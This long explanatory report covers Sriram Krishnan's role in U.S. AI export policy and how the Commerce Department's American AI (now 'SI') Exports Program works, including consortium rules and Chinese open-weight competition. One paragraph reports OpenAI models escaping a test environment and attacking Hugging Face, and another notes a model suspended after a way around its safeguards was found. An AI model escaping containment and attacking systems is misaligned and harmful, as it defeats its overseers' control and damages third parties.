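# Sriram Krishnan and the American AI Exports Program

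## Krishnan's role and the July 2025 executive order

The American AI Exports Program is a U.S. Department of Commerce program that helps American companies sell artificial intelligence abroad. It promotes the whole AI stack, which is all the technology a customer needs to run AI, from chips and data centers to models and applications. President Donald Trump told Commerce to set it up in July 2025, in Executive Order 14320. Commerce now calls it the American SI Exports Program, short for "Super Intelligence". The program is based on the view that the United States benefits when other countries use American technology and should therefore help them buy it. Sriram Krishnan argued for that view inside the White House, where he was senior policy adviser on AI until the end of June 2026.

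### Krishnan and the AI Action Plan

Krishnan came to government from the technology industry. He held senior product jobs at Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta) and Twitter, doing early work on the cloud service Windows Azure at Microsoft and working on mobile advertising at Facebook. He then became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he led international expansion and invested in AI infrastructure and consumer technology. The lawyer John Quinn gave this summary in *Inside White House AI Policy*, an episode of his podcast Law Disrupted. He recorded the interview with Krishnan on July 28, 2026, a little less than a month after Krishnan left government.

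At the White House, Krishnan worked with David Sacks, the administration's "AI and crypto czar". By Quinn's account, he worked with Commerce on AI export controls and the semiconductor supply chain, and dealt directly with allied governments that wanted computing power, advanced chips and some control over the AI they depend on. Krishnan says that hours before his swearing-in he entered the White House on a guest pass to brief officials on DeepSeek, a new Chinese model that people all the way up to the president were asking about. Within two weeks, he says, he was at an AI summit in Paris, where he spent a day with foreign ambassadors. By his account, many of them were angry that the Biden administration would not sell their countries technology that an American teenager could use. He told both stories later, in defense of his own policy, so they are better evidence of how he saw the problem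 than of what the ambassadors' governments thought.

The administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, in response to Trump's January 2025 order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which set a deadline of 180 days. The International Trade Administration, the export-promotion arm of Commerce, lists three aims for the plan: to accelerate innovation, to build AI infrastructure, and to lead in international diplomacy and security. Krishnan describes these aims more loosely. On innovation, he quotes Sacks, who wanted to "let Silicon Valley cook", by which Krishnan means less red tape. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise describes the plan as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations. On infrastructure, Krishnan talks about building data centers and bringing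 production back to the United States, which he describes as work still to do. His wording differs most from Commerce's on the third aim, where he talks about access rather than diplomacy and security. He says allies should be able to get the American stack "from chips on upwards". The exports program grew out of this third aim, and Commerce presents the program as one of the ways it is carrying out the plan.

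Sources differ on how much of the plan was Krishnan's work. According to the podcast's show notes, he "largely" developed it. Quinn, who mentions on air that his law firm represents Andreessen Horowitz, more mildly calls him "very involved in architecting" the plan. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, gives him a central role and reports that Sacks credited him with work on "policy initiatives and international diplomacy". Trump's January order formally assigned the plan to his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto, who was Sacks. It seems safe to call Krishnan one of the plan's architects, but not the author of Executive Order 14320. He and Quinn did not discuss who drafted the order, and Quinn and Constantin credit him for the plan, not the order.

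Export promotion was only part of Krishnan's work. Constantin reports that in May 2026 he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI give the government early access to new models, with 30 days to assess their capabilities and security risks before release. He also worked on a national framework for regulating AI, according to a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). On June 6, 2026, he announced that he would leave at the end of the month, and gave no reason. Constantin reports that he planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy. Seven weeks later he told Quinn only that he wanted to continue the work, and that he was being "mysterious and vague" about how.

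### The rule he opposed

Krishnan's complaint about the Biden administration concerns the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce published on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule would have required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, exempted a small group of close allies, and capped how much computing power most other countries could buy. Commerce never enforced it and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

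Krishnan conflated two events when he told Quinn that Trump, in his first few weeks in office, rescinded "the executive order" that had kept American technology from allies. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI at the start of his term, but the worldwide license requirement was in a Commerce regulation, which the administration did not abandon until May.

When the administration ended the Diffusion Rule, it dropped a worldwide restriction but kept the option of restricting particular countries besides China. In the same November document, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for Commerce, added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An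 export program might well want some of these countries as customers.

### Executive Order 14320

Trump signed the order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It is short, and most of its important provisions are in three sections.

The order opens by stating that the United States must lead in developing AI and ensure that the world adopts "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models". It gives two reasons, which are to strengthen relationships with allies and to continue American technological dominance. The policy section adds a third, to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. It names no adversary, though Krishnan makes clear that his own concern is China. Exporting standards and governance models is ambitious, because a country can buy American chips and still write its own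 rules for AI. The order contains much more on selling chips than on spreading American rules.

The executive order's main tool is the full-stack package, a single offer to foreign buyers that covers all five layers listed in the order. The table illustrates each layer using an imaginary customer, a foreign hospital system.

| Layer | What the order lists | Example for a hospital system |
|---|---|---|
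| Hardware and cloud | Chips, servers, accelerators, data center storage, cloud services, networking | Nvidia chips in a data center, which the hospitals use over a network |
| Data | Data pipelines and labeling systems | Software that gathers X-rays into one format, and a tool with which radiologists mark the tumors |
| Models | AI models and systems | A model that can interpret an image and write text about it |
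| Security | Measures for the security and cybersecurity of models and systems | Access controls that stop an intruder from copying the model or tampering with it |
| Applications | AI applications for specific uses, such as education, healthcare or agriculture | A program that drafts a radiology report for a doctor to check |

In November 2026, Commerce named its first 33 groups of exporters, including one led by the business software company Salesforce. Stan (2026) describes that group's package in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, on American infrastructure, and Informatica handles data governance. It includes Salesforce's own xGen models and models from other companies. Customers use them through Agentforce, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.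 Stan mentions no separate security product, although Commerce required every applicant to include a security layer.

Applicants must also describe how much of the hardware, if any, is made in American factories. The order sets no minimum share, so on its wording alone, a package built around chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese factory produces would qualify, provided the applicants disclosed where the chips were made.

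Only "industry-led consortia" may apply, a consortium here being a group of companies that jointly offers a package. Besides the five layers, each proposal must:

- identify the countries or regional blocs it is aimed at;
- explain, at a high level, who will build, own and operate the data centers;
- detail the federal incentives and support the companies want;
- comply with American export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies.

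Under the last requirement, a consortium that needs a license to ship chips to its chosen country still needs one after it is accepted into the program. The third requirement is unusual because applicants make the first proposal about what help they should get.

The secretary of commerce chooses among the proposals and must consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce designates each successful proposal a "priority AI export package", which gives it priority access to federal support. The State Department then takes over much of the work. The secretary of state chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an existing body of officials from several agencies, which coordinates the financing. The secretary of state must also develop a single government strategy for exporting American AI and its standards,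 coordinate partnerships with particular countries, help partners create regulatory conditions that suit American systems, and analyze foreign rules that put American products at a disadvantage.

The order lists, by statute, financing tools that three agencies already had. The Export-Import Bank makes direct loans and guarantees loans from other lenders. The International Development Finance Corporation can take equity stakes, co-finance projects, guarantee credit and insure investors against political risks such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance. The order provides no new money and applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". It gives AI exports higher priority for existing support. How much this helps an exporter depends on how many other applicants are waiting and how much the agencies have left to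 lend.

The order also sets few deadlines. Commerce had 90 days to "establish and implement" the program, and companies would have at most 90 days to respond once it issued a public call for proposals. The order sets no date for the call, the designations or any of the State Department's tasks. Commerce announced the program's launch on the ninetieth day, October 21, 2025, a date recorded in Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. But companies could not apply until more than five months later, on April 1, 2026, when Commerce opened the window described in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), so it is a stretch to say that Commerce had implemented the program in October. The window closed on June 30, just as Krishnan was leaving, and the first designations came on November 16, almost sixteen months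 after Trump signed the order.

### From AI to SI

The program was renamed between the close of applications and the first designations. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which requires federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". This applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to existing regulations, contracts, grants and archives. Webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes the order at length.

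A week before the order, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology seem fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The rationale in the order is instead that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, and the government's vocabulary should reflect that.

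Commerce was still using the old program name in an International Trade Administration statement issued after applications closed in the summer. By October 2, three days after Trump signed the order, its web page for the office meant to be the main gateway for these exports had become the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The November designations used the name American SI Exports Program. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the same change in its chip rule that month and cited Executive Order 14434 as the reason in a footnote.

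The name change does not affect what the program covers. For now, SI has the same legal definition that AI had in federal statute, although Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. The new name is easy to misread because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The program's packages contain the chips, models and software that Executive Order 14320 listed as AI in 2025, not superintelligence in that sense. Giella found in December that some federal agencies were still calling it AI.

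## Why Krishnan wants other countries to build on American AI

At an Axios summit in September 2025, Krishnan said that the AI race is about the whole stack of chips, models and applications, and that the aim is for most of the world to use the American one. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. By that measure, the United States could still lose with the most capable models in the world if most people used cheaper Chinese alternatives.

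He has made the case for pursuing market share abroad in pieces, over several interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. America's allies want American AI.
2. If the United States refuses to sell it to them, they will buy Chinese AI.
3. Once a country has built on one supplier's technology, it faces switching costs, the money and work needed to move to another's.
4. Those costs turn an early lead in sales into lasting market share.
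5. Lasting market share gives the United States economic and security advantages.

The argument holds up much better for chips and cloud services than for models, which customers can replace far more easily.

### How to measure market share

Axios reports that Krishnan suggested tracking "token inferences", meaning the tokens a model processes when people use it. A token is a small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of one. Because a language model handles a student's homework question and a bank's paperwork in the same units, tokens can be used to add up very different uses. *Tokenpolitik*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls tokens the "ultimate industrial output" of data centers and power grids.

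Axios adds that counting tokens is "much easier said than done", especially for Chinese technology, but doesn't make clear whether Krishnan said so himself. Companies that sell access to a model can count its tokens but rarely have to publish the number. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, modify them and run the model on their own machine without telling the developer, so nobody can count all its tokens. Models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and some use far more than others to reach the same answer.

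Token counts also don't reflect price. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study of competition between China and the advanced democracies, describes how the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending while its developers' token use grew exponentially, partly by making cheaper Chinese models the default for its engineers. If many companies did the same, China's share of tokens would soar while its share of revenue stayed low.

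A token can also be American at one layer and Chinese at another. Suppose a government uses 100 billion tokens a month, all generated on Nvidia chips. A Chinese open-weight model, which the government downloaded for free, generates 80 billion of them, and an American model that it pays for generates the other 20 billion. Local programmers wrote all the applications. The American share is 100% measured by chips, 20% by models and zero by applications. Measured by what the government pays model developers, it is 100%, since the Chinese developer gets nothing. Krishnan's metric needs a rule for combining these numbers, and he did not give one in these interviews.

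No public count of tokens by country seems to exist, and the CSIS essay does not estimate market shares by layer. Rhodium Group does, though mostly for supply rather than use. It divides the technology into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4. It averages the product scores within each part of a layer, then averages the parts to score the layer. It compares China with a "G7+" bloc of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The table gives its conclusions on five layers.

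| Layer | Rhodium Group's verdict | One of its figures |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | Taiwan's TSMC has over 11 times as much capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometers as China's Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometers |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | The United States had 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025, and China 15% |
| AI models | Parity | Chinese models made up 41% of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and American ones 31% |
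| Network equipment | G7+ slight edge | Huawei and ZTE have made about half of sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 since 2018 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China made 47% of the world's smartphone exports in 2023 |

These figures do not measure American market share in Krishnan's sense. TSMC is Taiwanese, and two South Korean companies make about 85% of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. The computing figure, which Rhodium Group takes from the research group Epoch AI, mostly reflects data centers inside the United States, so it does not show what the rest of the world runs on.

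The download figures are even harder to interpret. Nobody can download the models behind ChatGPT or Claude from Hugging Face, so the figures leave out the most popular American products. One downloaded copy may also sit unused while another serves a million people. The figures are good evidence that Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, but weak evidence about who leads in AI use overall.

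Rhodium Group also objects to defining the stack as chips, models and applications, as Krishnan does, because this leaves out much of what China is good at. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical raw materials, and it dominates the magnets and batteries that go into robots and drones. If AI moves from data centers into factories and vehicles, a country could use American chips and models and still depend heavily on China.

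### Would allies buy Chinese AI instead?

Krishnan's evidence that allies want American technology includes the anger of ambassadors he met in Paris, who he says reminded him that their countries were helping the United States in other ways. There is also broader evidence that countries want AI infrastructure. According to CSIS, the International Development Finance Corporation reports that partner governments now request investment in AI data centers more than anything else. Rhodium Group calculates that the data center projects announced in India since 2025 would total nearly 20 gigawatts if companies built them all. Countries turn to American suppliers partly because, as Rhodium Group notes, only the United States can currently provide AI infrastructure at scale.

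But if only the United States can provide the technology, allies could not easily have bought it from China. Huawei reportedly tried to export small numbers of its Ascend AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group says the efforts "fizzled under the threat of US backlash". Huawei also has few chips to spare. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processor dies, the core component, for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Ascend chips in 2027, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could mean fewer are finished. By comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. Huawei's flagship system also uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, a serious drawback where electricity is scarce.

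A country that could not get Nvidia chips in 2025 would probably have waited or rented computing power elsewhere rather than built on Huawei's chips. The Diffusion Rule capped exports of chips, the part of the AI stack where China had the least to sell. Krishnan's warning is more convincing for models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, within weeks of its release in early 2025. Carnegie also expects China to export AI chips widely if it learns to make competitive ones at scale.

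In a May 2025 interview with the technology talk show TBPN, Krishnan compared this danger to Huawei's success in 5G mobile networks. He said that America starts ahead this time because Nvidia, AMD and the leading model developers are all American. This account comes from TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025), a machine-written summary that is more reliable for his reasoning than for his exact words.

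Huawei's rise depended on government support as well as selling early. According to Rhodium Group, Beijing reportedly told Chinese mobile carriers to reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and later more than 90% for 5G. The two companies expanded abroad from that protected market with generous export financing and diplomatic support. Huawei could repeat some of this in AI. CSIS notes that Huawei can offer governments a package of data centers, chips, software, training and maintenance. Even with a weaker chip, CSIS adds, an affordable package can appeal if it comes from a company that already knows the country's network and ministries. If 5G is the right precedent, American companies will need not only permission to sell in poorer countries but also competitive prices and financing.

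### Why customers might stay

Krishnan argues that early sales last, and his example is Microsoft, where he once worked. People wrote programs for Windows, saved their files in Office formats and trained their staff on both, so switching became more expensive each year. According to TBPN Digest, he expects the same from AI. Once a country has spent heavily on American hardware, optimized models to run on it and built applications around those models, switching to a Chinese alternative would be prohibitively expensive, even if the software interface allowed it.

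Nvidia's chips come closest to this. Developers program them through CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform, which *Stack battles* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for AI development and one source of Nvidia's durable advantage. A customer switching to Huawei chips has to buy new machines and also adapt software written for CUDA. Some outside experts share Krishnan's hope. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, includes helping to "lock in an enduring advantage" over Chinese competitors in its recommendations for the exports program (CNAS, 2025), although it would give the benefit to exporters from allied countries too.

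A model is much easier to leave. Werdmuller (2026) argues in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* that someone can use ChatGPT today and Claude tomorrow with little effect on their work, and that programmers can often send the same prompt to a different model. Werdmuller thinks customers stay because of the services around a model, such as contracts and connections to a company's other systems. Rhodium Group likewise concludes that "lock-in is hard to achieve" for models, and notes that many companies already use several at once.

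Buying American chips also doesn't commit anyone to American models. The government in the invented country above would have to pay a lot to leave Nvidia, but it could keep its chips and change models whenever it liked. According to CSIS, many companies in the United States are already experimenting with Chinese models on American platforms.

Krishnan is right that switching models takes some work. A hospital that has tested a diagnostic program with one model must test it again with the next, and a company that has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on its own data, must fine-tune the new one too. But this extra work favors whichever model the customer chose first, so it puts the United States at a disadvantage when that model is Chinese.

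The 5G comparison also fits badly with the Windows one. Mobile networks are expensive to replace, and Western companies were well established in them. Yet Rhodium Group finds that China, which started from zero in the 2000s, now matches the G7+ bloc in global sales of radio equipment. Each new generation of networks gave carriers a reason to buy new equipment and a chance to reconsider their supplier. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so their buyers will often get that chance. CUDA will give many of them a reason to stay with Nvidia, but probably a weaker one if Chinese chips become much cheaper or Chinese software becomes easier to use.

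### Chinese open-weight models and Krishnan's reply

Open-weight models are the biggest problem for the lock-in argument. Users can run them on any suitable hardware or rent them from any of several cloud companies, and no one can take back a downloaded copy. The best ones are mostly Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese labs "the global default for open-weight AI". According to *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, developers had built more than 100,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. The paper describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

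Chinese models are also nearly as capable as the best American ones. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within a day overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a prominent leaderboard for front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says no Chinese model had done that before. A single leaderboard exaggerates how close the models are, though. Rhodium Group finds, using an index that combines more than 50 tests, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

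For many buyers, a model that is a few months behind is good enough if it costs much less. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* loosely describes the trade-off as "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the price. Rhodium Group says companies can cut the cost of running AI by up to 90% if they send simple, high-volume work to cheap Chinese models and save expensive American ones for hard problems.

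Krishnan accepts most of this. When Quinn said China was ahead in open-weight models, Krishnan called the Chinese models "very, very good" and said American alternatives, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma, were close but "probably not ahead". He argues that America must win on open weights too. He says companies want models they can control, customize and inspect, and don't want to pay top prices for routine work. In the May 2025 interview, he also objected to Chinese models because they carry the Chinese government's values and censorship, and hoped Meta's Llama or a forthcoming OpenAI model would decisively beat them. Fourteen months later, he was still waiting for an American model to do so.

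Krishnan's best example is a security breach in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to respond, but their safety guardrails blocked its requests. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own computers to contain the attack. Krishnan called this "a wonderful advertisement for open weight models" and said he would have much preferred the model to be American.

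Better American open-weight models would address the market-share problem but would do little to lock customers in. Customers could drop them as easily as they can drop Qwen, and could run them on Chinese chips if those became good enough. The models might still help indirectly, because a company such as Nvidia can give away a model that runs especially well on its chips and earn money from the hardware.

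China has the reverse problem. Its models are popular, but Rhodium Group points out that freely licensed models bring their developers little direct revenue, and that some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It expects Beijing to try to use the models' popularity to sell Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centers. This may not work, since a country that uses Qwen on Nvidia chips has no technical need to buy anything else from China. That is somewhat reassuring for Krishnan, because China's lead in downloads may not last either.

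### What market share would bring

Krishnan told Axios that the goal was both economic dominance and national security. Economically, sales abroad give American companies money to develop the next generation of products. In a dispute with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over chip sales to China, Krishnan similarly argues that American sales there deprive Huawei of revenue. Axios notes an inconsistency in the administration's policy, which requires Nvidia to hand over a cut of those sales even though the administration wants the company to grow.

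Revenue and market share can also diverge. Rhodium Group thinks weaker performance could shut Chinese models out of the most complex and perhaps most lucrative work. American companies might then earn most of the money while processing a minority of the tokens. By Krishnan's metric, that would be a loss, at least for models, although it might be good for the American economy.

The security advantage comes partly from control. If American companies run the data centers, they can check who uses the chips, and Washington can threaten to cut off a customer. But the more readily the United States uses this control, the more reason other countries have to choose technology it cannot switch off. In 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users days after launching it. Rhodium Group describes this as an export control shutdown that followed the discovery of a way around the model's safeguards. It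 says the shutdown revived debate about the risks of depending on American models and made Chinese open-weight models more attractive.

### How large is the lead?

Krishnan told a Politico summit in September 2025 that the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it built decisively, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). In July 2026 he told Quinn that America was "absolutely in the lead" but that "the lead is small", because developers can build open-weight models that come very close to the best closed ones.

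The two statements are compatible. The earlier one was a prediction that depended on building enough data centers and power supply, while the later one described the situation at the time. According to TBPN Digest, he had already acknowledged in May 2025 that DeepSeek had shown the lead to be narrower than people thought. Still, the change in emphasis matters for his argument. A small lead makes it more urgent to sell abroad now, but it also makes early sales less likely to settle the race, because customers will soon have good alternatives.

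To defend the view that America leads, Krishnan asked Quinn which models he used, and Quinn named Claude and OpenAI's. Krishnan also pointed out that the best-funded AI companies are American. Neither is strong evidence about market share abroad, which he says is what counts. He could have made a stronger case with chips and cloud services. Rhodium Group expects Chinese cloud companies to have limited capacity to challenge American expansion abroad through 2030, which gives American companies a few years to sell data centers while China is short of chips. Rhodium calls this opening the "basic insight" behind the exports program.

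## How the Commerce Department's program works

Commerce is trying to exploit that opening with what it calls a "menu" of American AI packages, which U.S. officials abroad will offer to foreign governments and companies. Companies can take part through two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers all five layers of the AI stack. It goes on the menu and doesn't need a particular customer when it applies. An on-demand consortium forms around a specific deal and has to cover only the layers that deal requires, according to *AI Consortia*, a Commerce Department web page for applicants. The first 33 packages are all pre-set.

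After the October 2025 launch, Commerce asked for public comments on how to run the program, with a November 28 deadline (Federal Register, 2025). It then extended the comment period at industry's request, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* (2025). By March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) was describing the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion". The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which contains the rules for those consortia, appeared in the Federal Register on April 10, nine days after applications opened.

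### Forming a consortium

Every consortium needs an anchor member, which submits the proposal and deals with Commerce on behalf of the others. The anchor must be an American company without a foreign parent, have sold abroad before, and be able to manage delivery in several countries. The company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value must also be a member. A company can supply several layers and belong to several consortia.

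In *America's AI Exports Program*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had asked Commerce to drop the consortium requirement for all-American offers. It argued that many large companies can supply the full stack themselves, and that members of a consortium have to agree on who leads, who bears the costs and who is liable if something goes wrong. Commerce kept the word "consortium" but set no minimum number of members and required no particular legal structure, so a company with its own cloud, models and applications could apparently apply alone.

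Companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. Other foreign companies can join, and how much they can supply depends on the layer. A German software company such as SAP could be the main supplier of applications in any market. But a foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware, or provide a proprietary model, only if Commerce makes it a "National Champion Enterprise". Commerce reserves this status for exceptional cases and allows it only in packages for the company's home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French model developer Mistral, which could supply the models in a package for France if American companies supplied the hardware.

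### American hardware and models

The executive order set no minimum for American-made hardware, but Commerce's call introduced a benchmark of 51% of the hardware's total value. The benchmark counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. For example, a package with $100 million of hardware might include $60 million of chips, with $10 million of that value from American manufacturing, and $40 million of servers, cooling and networking equipment, with $35 million from American manufacturing. The hardware would have 45% American content and miss the benchmark, even if every brand in the package were American.

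If a consortium reaches the 51% benchmark, Commerce presumes that the package's hardware is American enough. If it falls short, Commerce may ask for changes or decide that the package is in the national interest anyway. This flexibility is probably necessary while Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but it means that the program may do less for American factories than one might expect from the 51% figure. The rules also seem to allow some Chinese components, since applicants must disclose hardware from Chinese companies, but those companies are banned only as members, subcontractors and local partners.

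The rules for models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to a model, unless Commerce grants the home-country exception. Open-weight models can also qualify if an American company deploys, secures and supports them. A package for Brazil could therefore include Mistral's open-weight models but not its proprietary ones.

Commerce will not designate any package that includes an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. That rules out Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, the models Krishnan worries about most. It is less clear what happens when an American company builds its own model on top of Qwen, as many developers do. The rule also prevents a consortium from matching a Chinese competitor's price by using the same free Chinese model, so it needs a cheap American or allied one.

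### Package size and cloud services

IFP worried that Commerce would favor packages the size of a data center. As a warning, it cited a one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced for Kenya in May 2024. By September 2025, construction had reportedly not begun, partly because demand was too low. IFP suggested that poorer countries might start with an "AI in a box", a small set of machines with software already installed, which can run without an internet connection. Chinese companies already sell similar products, mostly in China, though Huawei and iFlytek advertise one for nearly 70 foreign countries.

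It also asked Commerce to count cloud services run by American companies as exports, and ideally to favor them. A customer can start using an existing data center immediately, while a new one can take years to build. The American operator can check who its customers are and cut off anyone who misuses the chips. Because the operator also sells software and support, a Chinese company has to compete with the whole service. If the United States sells only the hardware, the buyer can run Chinese software on it.

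Commerce met both requests partway. The call lists cloud services as part of the hardware layer, though Commerce stated no preference for them. Commerce says it will interpret all the layers "expansively" so that companies can offer products that customers can use. A buyer can also take just part of a pre-set package. A consortium must therefore be able to offer all five layers, but a ministry that wants only a tutoring program need not buy a data center.

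### Security

Each proposal must describe how the consortium will protect its software, its AI systems and its customers' privacy, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards it will follow. It must also flag any products, destinations or uses that might fall under export controls, and explain how the companies will comply. Commerce does not prescribe one set of safeguards for every package.

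IFP wanted the same minimum safeguards for all packages that give foreign customers direct access to large amounts of computing power. These would include checks on customers and measures against chip smuggling, with extra measures for risky destinations, such as verifying where chips are. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* also proposes location checks. The think tank, founded by former Trump officials, supports the program but thinks it needs stronger security guarantees. It complains that exporters faced rigorous license reviews for the United Arab Emirates but could send most chips to Malaysia, a center for smuggling to China, without a license. It wants to replace these rules with one licensing process, tied to the program, in which scrutiny depends on the amount of computing power and the risk that it will be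 diverted.

Commerce has since dealt with the Malaysian example, though not by creating a single process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule covers Malaysia but generally exempts companies with American headquarters. A consortium can avoid the new license if an American company owns and runs the Malaysian data center, but not if it sells the chips to a Malaysian operator. In the five countries under the rule, this exemption gives American-run cloud services much of the preference IFP wanted.

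### Review without a score

Commerce consults the other agencies named in the executive order, then decides whether each eligible proposal serves the national interest. It considers whether the proposal follows the rules, advances the order's goals, protects national security and has sound cybersecurity, and it can weigh these factors differently for each proposal. Commerce set no cap on the number of designations and committed to designating every proposal it finds to be in the national interest.

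A formula for comparing a farming application for Kenya with a data center for Japan would be hard to write, but GPPi warns that giving Commerce so much discretion leaves room for cronyism. Commerce promises to notify applicants of its decision but doesn't promise to explain it, so unsuccessful applicants may revise their proposals and reapply without knowing exactly why they were rejected.

Commerce also leaves most of the choice of markets to the applicants. They must describe the foreign competition in the markets they name, but they don't need a buyer, and letters of intent are optional. A proposal is stronger if American support could sway a customer choosing between American and Chinese technology. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, object that Commerce is leaving the main strategic decisions to industry while telling companies little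 about which markets matter or what foreign buyers want. IFP similarly recommended concentrating on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. IFP's *Sam Winter-Levy* page lists the IFP report among Winter-Levy's work, so the two critiques are not independent.

Commerce had received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). GPPi notes that officials said this exceeded expectations, while former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more. Both could be true if the department had lowered its expectations by then.

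Commerce aimed to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days. On that schedule, a complete application submitted on the last day of the window would have received a decision around September 19. Commerce announced its first 33 designations on November 16, about two months later. They represent 42% of the applications, a share that could rise if Commerce approves more.

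The 33 packages have only 19 anchor companies because several companies lead more than one group. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake among the anchors. These companies have little need for introductions to foreign customers, but smaller members of their consortia might need them.

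### One package, layer by layer

Salesforce's package uses little of the company's own technology at the bottom of the stack and much more at the top. Kendall Collins, who runs Salesforce's government cloud business, leads the bid, according to Stan.

| Layer | What Salesforce supplies | What comes from others |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Hyperforce, the architecture on which its cloud products run | American infrastructure, from suppliers Stan does not name |
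| Data | Data governance from Informatica, which Salesforce bought in 2025 | No outside supplier named |
| Models | Its own xGen models | Models from other companies, also unnamed |
| Security | No separate product named | No outside supplier named |
| Applications | Agentforce, for building and running AI agents | No outside supplier named |

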